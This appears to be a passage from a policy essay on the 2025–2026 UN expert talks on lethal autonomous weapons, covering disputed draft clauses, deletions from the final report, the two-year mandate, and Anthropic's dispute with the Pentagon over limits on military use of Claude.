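Delegates also argued about weapons sent against a "specific group of targets", which the definition leaves out. According to the chair, this means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation of vehicles. In a debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ireland objected that the exception ignored time and distance. If soldiers identify six trucks and a missile arrives two minutes later, their assessment is probably still right, but if the weapon searches for six hours, the trucks may have left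 and others may have taken their place. Ireland supported a Brazilian proposal and thought the exception could let problematic weapons escape the rules.

Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!, points out that in a networked force, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire. The combination can change from strike to strike, in which case nobody can list the weapon's parts in advance, even if every rule inside it is simple. Read literally, the definition might even cover equipment that is merely capable of contributing to a strike, which could then need legal review as part of a weapon.

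### Clauses that favor narrow weapons

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft called the rolling text, which the chair revised as delegates commented. The version of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (2025), contained several measures that are easier to satisfy with a simple weapon in a small area than with a capable one that roams.

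| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Weapons it favors | What happened in the final week of talks |
|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration and area | Weapons with few possible targets and short missions | Remained in the chair's proposals |
| Limit the number of engagements | Weapons that strike once or a few times | The chair proposed dropping it; the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted it back |
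| Prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission parameters | Weapons with a fixed profile | Remained under discussion on the last day |
| Make timely deactivation possible, or build in self-destruction or a similar mechanism | Weapons that someone can switch off or that soon expire | Human Rights Watch urged states to keep the ability to deactivate |
| Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | Weapons aimed at ships, radars and other objectives by nature | The ICRC asked the group to restore an explicit limit to objectives by nature |

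These measures would not favor every simple weapon. An old pressure mine has a fixed profile and a very small perimeter, but it stays active for decades and can be set off by people. A radar seeker with a nine-hour fuel supply does much better. A weapon capable of judgment might also do much better if it attacked only warships in a marked area of sea and its judgment could never widen the list of targets.

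The clause on mission parameters comes closest to a direct choice between the two kinds of weapon. Under the December text, a system could not significantly change its own parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Israel wanted to permit changes unless they would violate humanitarian law, arguing that updates may happen lawfully within limits set in advance. Under Israel's wording, a system could, on its own, start searching a new area or attacking a new type of vehicle, provided the result was lawful. In practice, the system would often have to determine whether it was.

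Israel knows these weapons well, since its companies developed the Harpy and the Harop, but it also has a commercial and military interest in keeping the rules loose. Its argument is strongest for small adjustments such as navigation. Turkey addressed those more narrowly in a statement on the last day, which the United Nations transcribed. It understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within parameters that a person had already authorized. A built-in veto would easily fit this reading, because a weapon that holds fire stays within its orders.

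Delegates who wanted to limit the number of engagements had a good practical argument. Norway said that requiring fresh authorization after a certain number of strikes keeps the results in line with what the commander intended. In the earlier example of 500 drones with a shared fault, stopping each drone after its first strike prevented 4,500 wrongful strikes. The chair's proposed text still referred to the "scale" of an operation, which Norway accepted would include the number of strikes. But a commander is more likely to apply a limit on strikes if the rules mention it explicitly.

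No clause set a figure for hours, square kilometers or strikes. The ICRC pointed this out in the debate transcribed by the United Nations, to argue that the measures were a modest minimum that left details to each case. Israel and Canada did not regard them as cumulative requirements, and Israel wanted the text to describe them as tools to use "where appropriate". Even under the December draft, states only "should" take these measures. A government could therefore allow a twelve-hour search over thousands of square kilometers and still describe the weapon as limited.

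An Irish proposal would have required people to retain the capacity to act on their judgments throughout a system's operation. Singapore objected that incoming threats can reach an air-defense system within seconds, too soon for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway, which supported wording close to Ireland's, answered that people would need this capacity only when the law required a new judgment. It also said that an assessment before activation is sometimes enough, but not always, because attackers must reassess as circumstances change.

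After that exchange, the two legal camps are closer than their slogans imply. A ship's gun firing at a missile over open sea may need no new judgment, but a munition circling a town for an hour almost certainly will.

### Cuts to the final report

The group officially adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but delegates had stopped the clock that afternoon and finished early the next day. Austria then complained to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

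A day before the talks ended, the chair removed a paragraph, carried over from the December draft, that told states to refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to a United Nations transcript of a session on 3 September, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. He left the matter to future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

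In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch lists further cuts to the text and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it. The final version covers only humanitarian law instead of all international law, and it no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

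Those last four words matter most for the choice between weapons. A rule requiring explainable weapons would have put pressure on developers of learned and judgment-capable systems but barely affected the makers of simple ones, so removing it helps the more complex weapons. A reliability requirement would not favor simple weapons as clearly, since a capable system might prove more reliable than a heat seeker in a crowded area.

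The chair told the preparatory meeting that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. On 3 September he had softened this requirement from ensuring that people do understand to ensuring that they can, because actual understanding is difficult to guarantee. A commander might meet the softer requirement by making a manual available, even if nobody on the staff had read it.

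The limits on target types, duration and area probably survived in some form. Human Rights Watch does not list them among the cuts, although Bonnie Docherty, speaking for the organization on 1 September, had specifically asked states to keep them (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). The chair also said the report specifies how people exercise control and what measures they should take. The clause on mission parameters was still in the text on the last afternoon, when Turkey recorded its understanding of it. The explicit limit on the number of engagements and the restriction to objectives by nature were more likely to have been cut, because delegates were still asking for both to be restored during the final week.

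Turkey's statement also shows that a consensus text may commit a government to very little. Turkey accepted the word "must" only as a reflection of duties that each state already has, and it denied that the references to control and human judgment create any new standard. Two governments could therefore endorse the same paragraph and set very different limits on a weapon.

### Two more years of talks

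The CCW's Review Conference considered the report in November. On 21 November the convention's 128 member states gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an international instrument, Jurist reports. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The convention works by consensus, and major military powers, including the United States and Russia, had blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

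The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted it, and Stop Killer Robots said it delayed prohibitions on weapons that target people. Both views are understandable, because the group can now draft rules but may spend two years on a non-binding text. Existing humanitarian law still applies, as do national policies such as Directive 3000.09.

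In September, Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's members, a majority. By November, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The two counts use different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure growth in support. Neither count is evidence about which weapons are safer. States may support a treaty to protect civilians, but also because they fear weapons that only richer neighbors can build. Bangladesh's delegate described arms control as a calculation of security, rarely an act of goodwill.

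### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI developers know more than diplomats about how their models fail. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove two restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude, which barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or to power fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the restriction on weapons in a public statement that month. He wrote that frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that such weapons would need safeguards that did not yet exist. He thought they might eventually be critical to national defense, and said that Anthropic had offered to help the department make the technology more reliable.

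The Pentagon responded by insisting on "any lawful use" and resisting additional restrictions in the contract, according to the Lieber Institute. It did not respond that the models were reliable. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set limits that the law does not. The department then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company challenged the designation in court. OpenAI reached a separate agreement with the Pentagon that referred to existing policy requirements for human control.

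Amodei's statement deserves some weight because it put Anthropic's government business at risk. But the company also has a reputation for safety to protect, and it could want to avoid blame for a weapon's mistakes. Amodei was also judging the models of early 2026, and the leading companies have since released much stronger ones. In the November test, Claude Opus 5.5 usually labeled an Iranian school a military target, which suggests that greater capability had not solved the problem. But that test did not involve a weapon or compare the model with trained officers who had the same file.

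Amodei's testimony also covers only the AI side of the comparison, and a heat-seeking weapon might do even worse than a frontier model in a crowded town.

A ban on using Claude in fully autonomous weapons also doesn't stop it from helping people choose targets, as it reportedly did in Iran. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) argues that having a human in the loop is not enough to make that use safe. If software builds a target's profile, the person approving the strike may lack the information to judge whether it is lawful. On this view, decision-support systems can undermine human judgment as much as autonomous weapons can. An extreme example would be the Israeli officers who described spending 20 seconds on each name.

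### Which statements outsiders can check

Testimony is most useful when outsiders can check it. Singapore's claim about air defense, for example, depends on a radar's range and a missile's speed. Anyone with those two figures can calculate how many seconds an operator would have, without relying on Singapore's word.

To check Russia's claim that autonomous weapons reduce harm, an outsider would need to know how many strikes Russian weapons made and what they hit. Checking the American claim that targeting software can protect civilians would require the same kind of count. Amodei's claim about reliability could be much better supported if Anthropic published its models' error rates on realistic targeting tasks, including cases where the file contains false information.

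Concessions are also useful evidence, because speakers have less reason to invent them. The ICRC accepts that the law doesn't always require direct control of a weapon. Norway, which wants strong rules on human control, accepts that an assessment before activation can sometimes be enough. Both concessions support using simple weapons against military objects in places without civilians. On the other side, Amodei was willing to see fully autonomous weapons built one day, but in 2026 he would not let his company's models control them.
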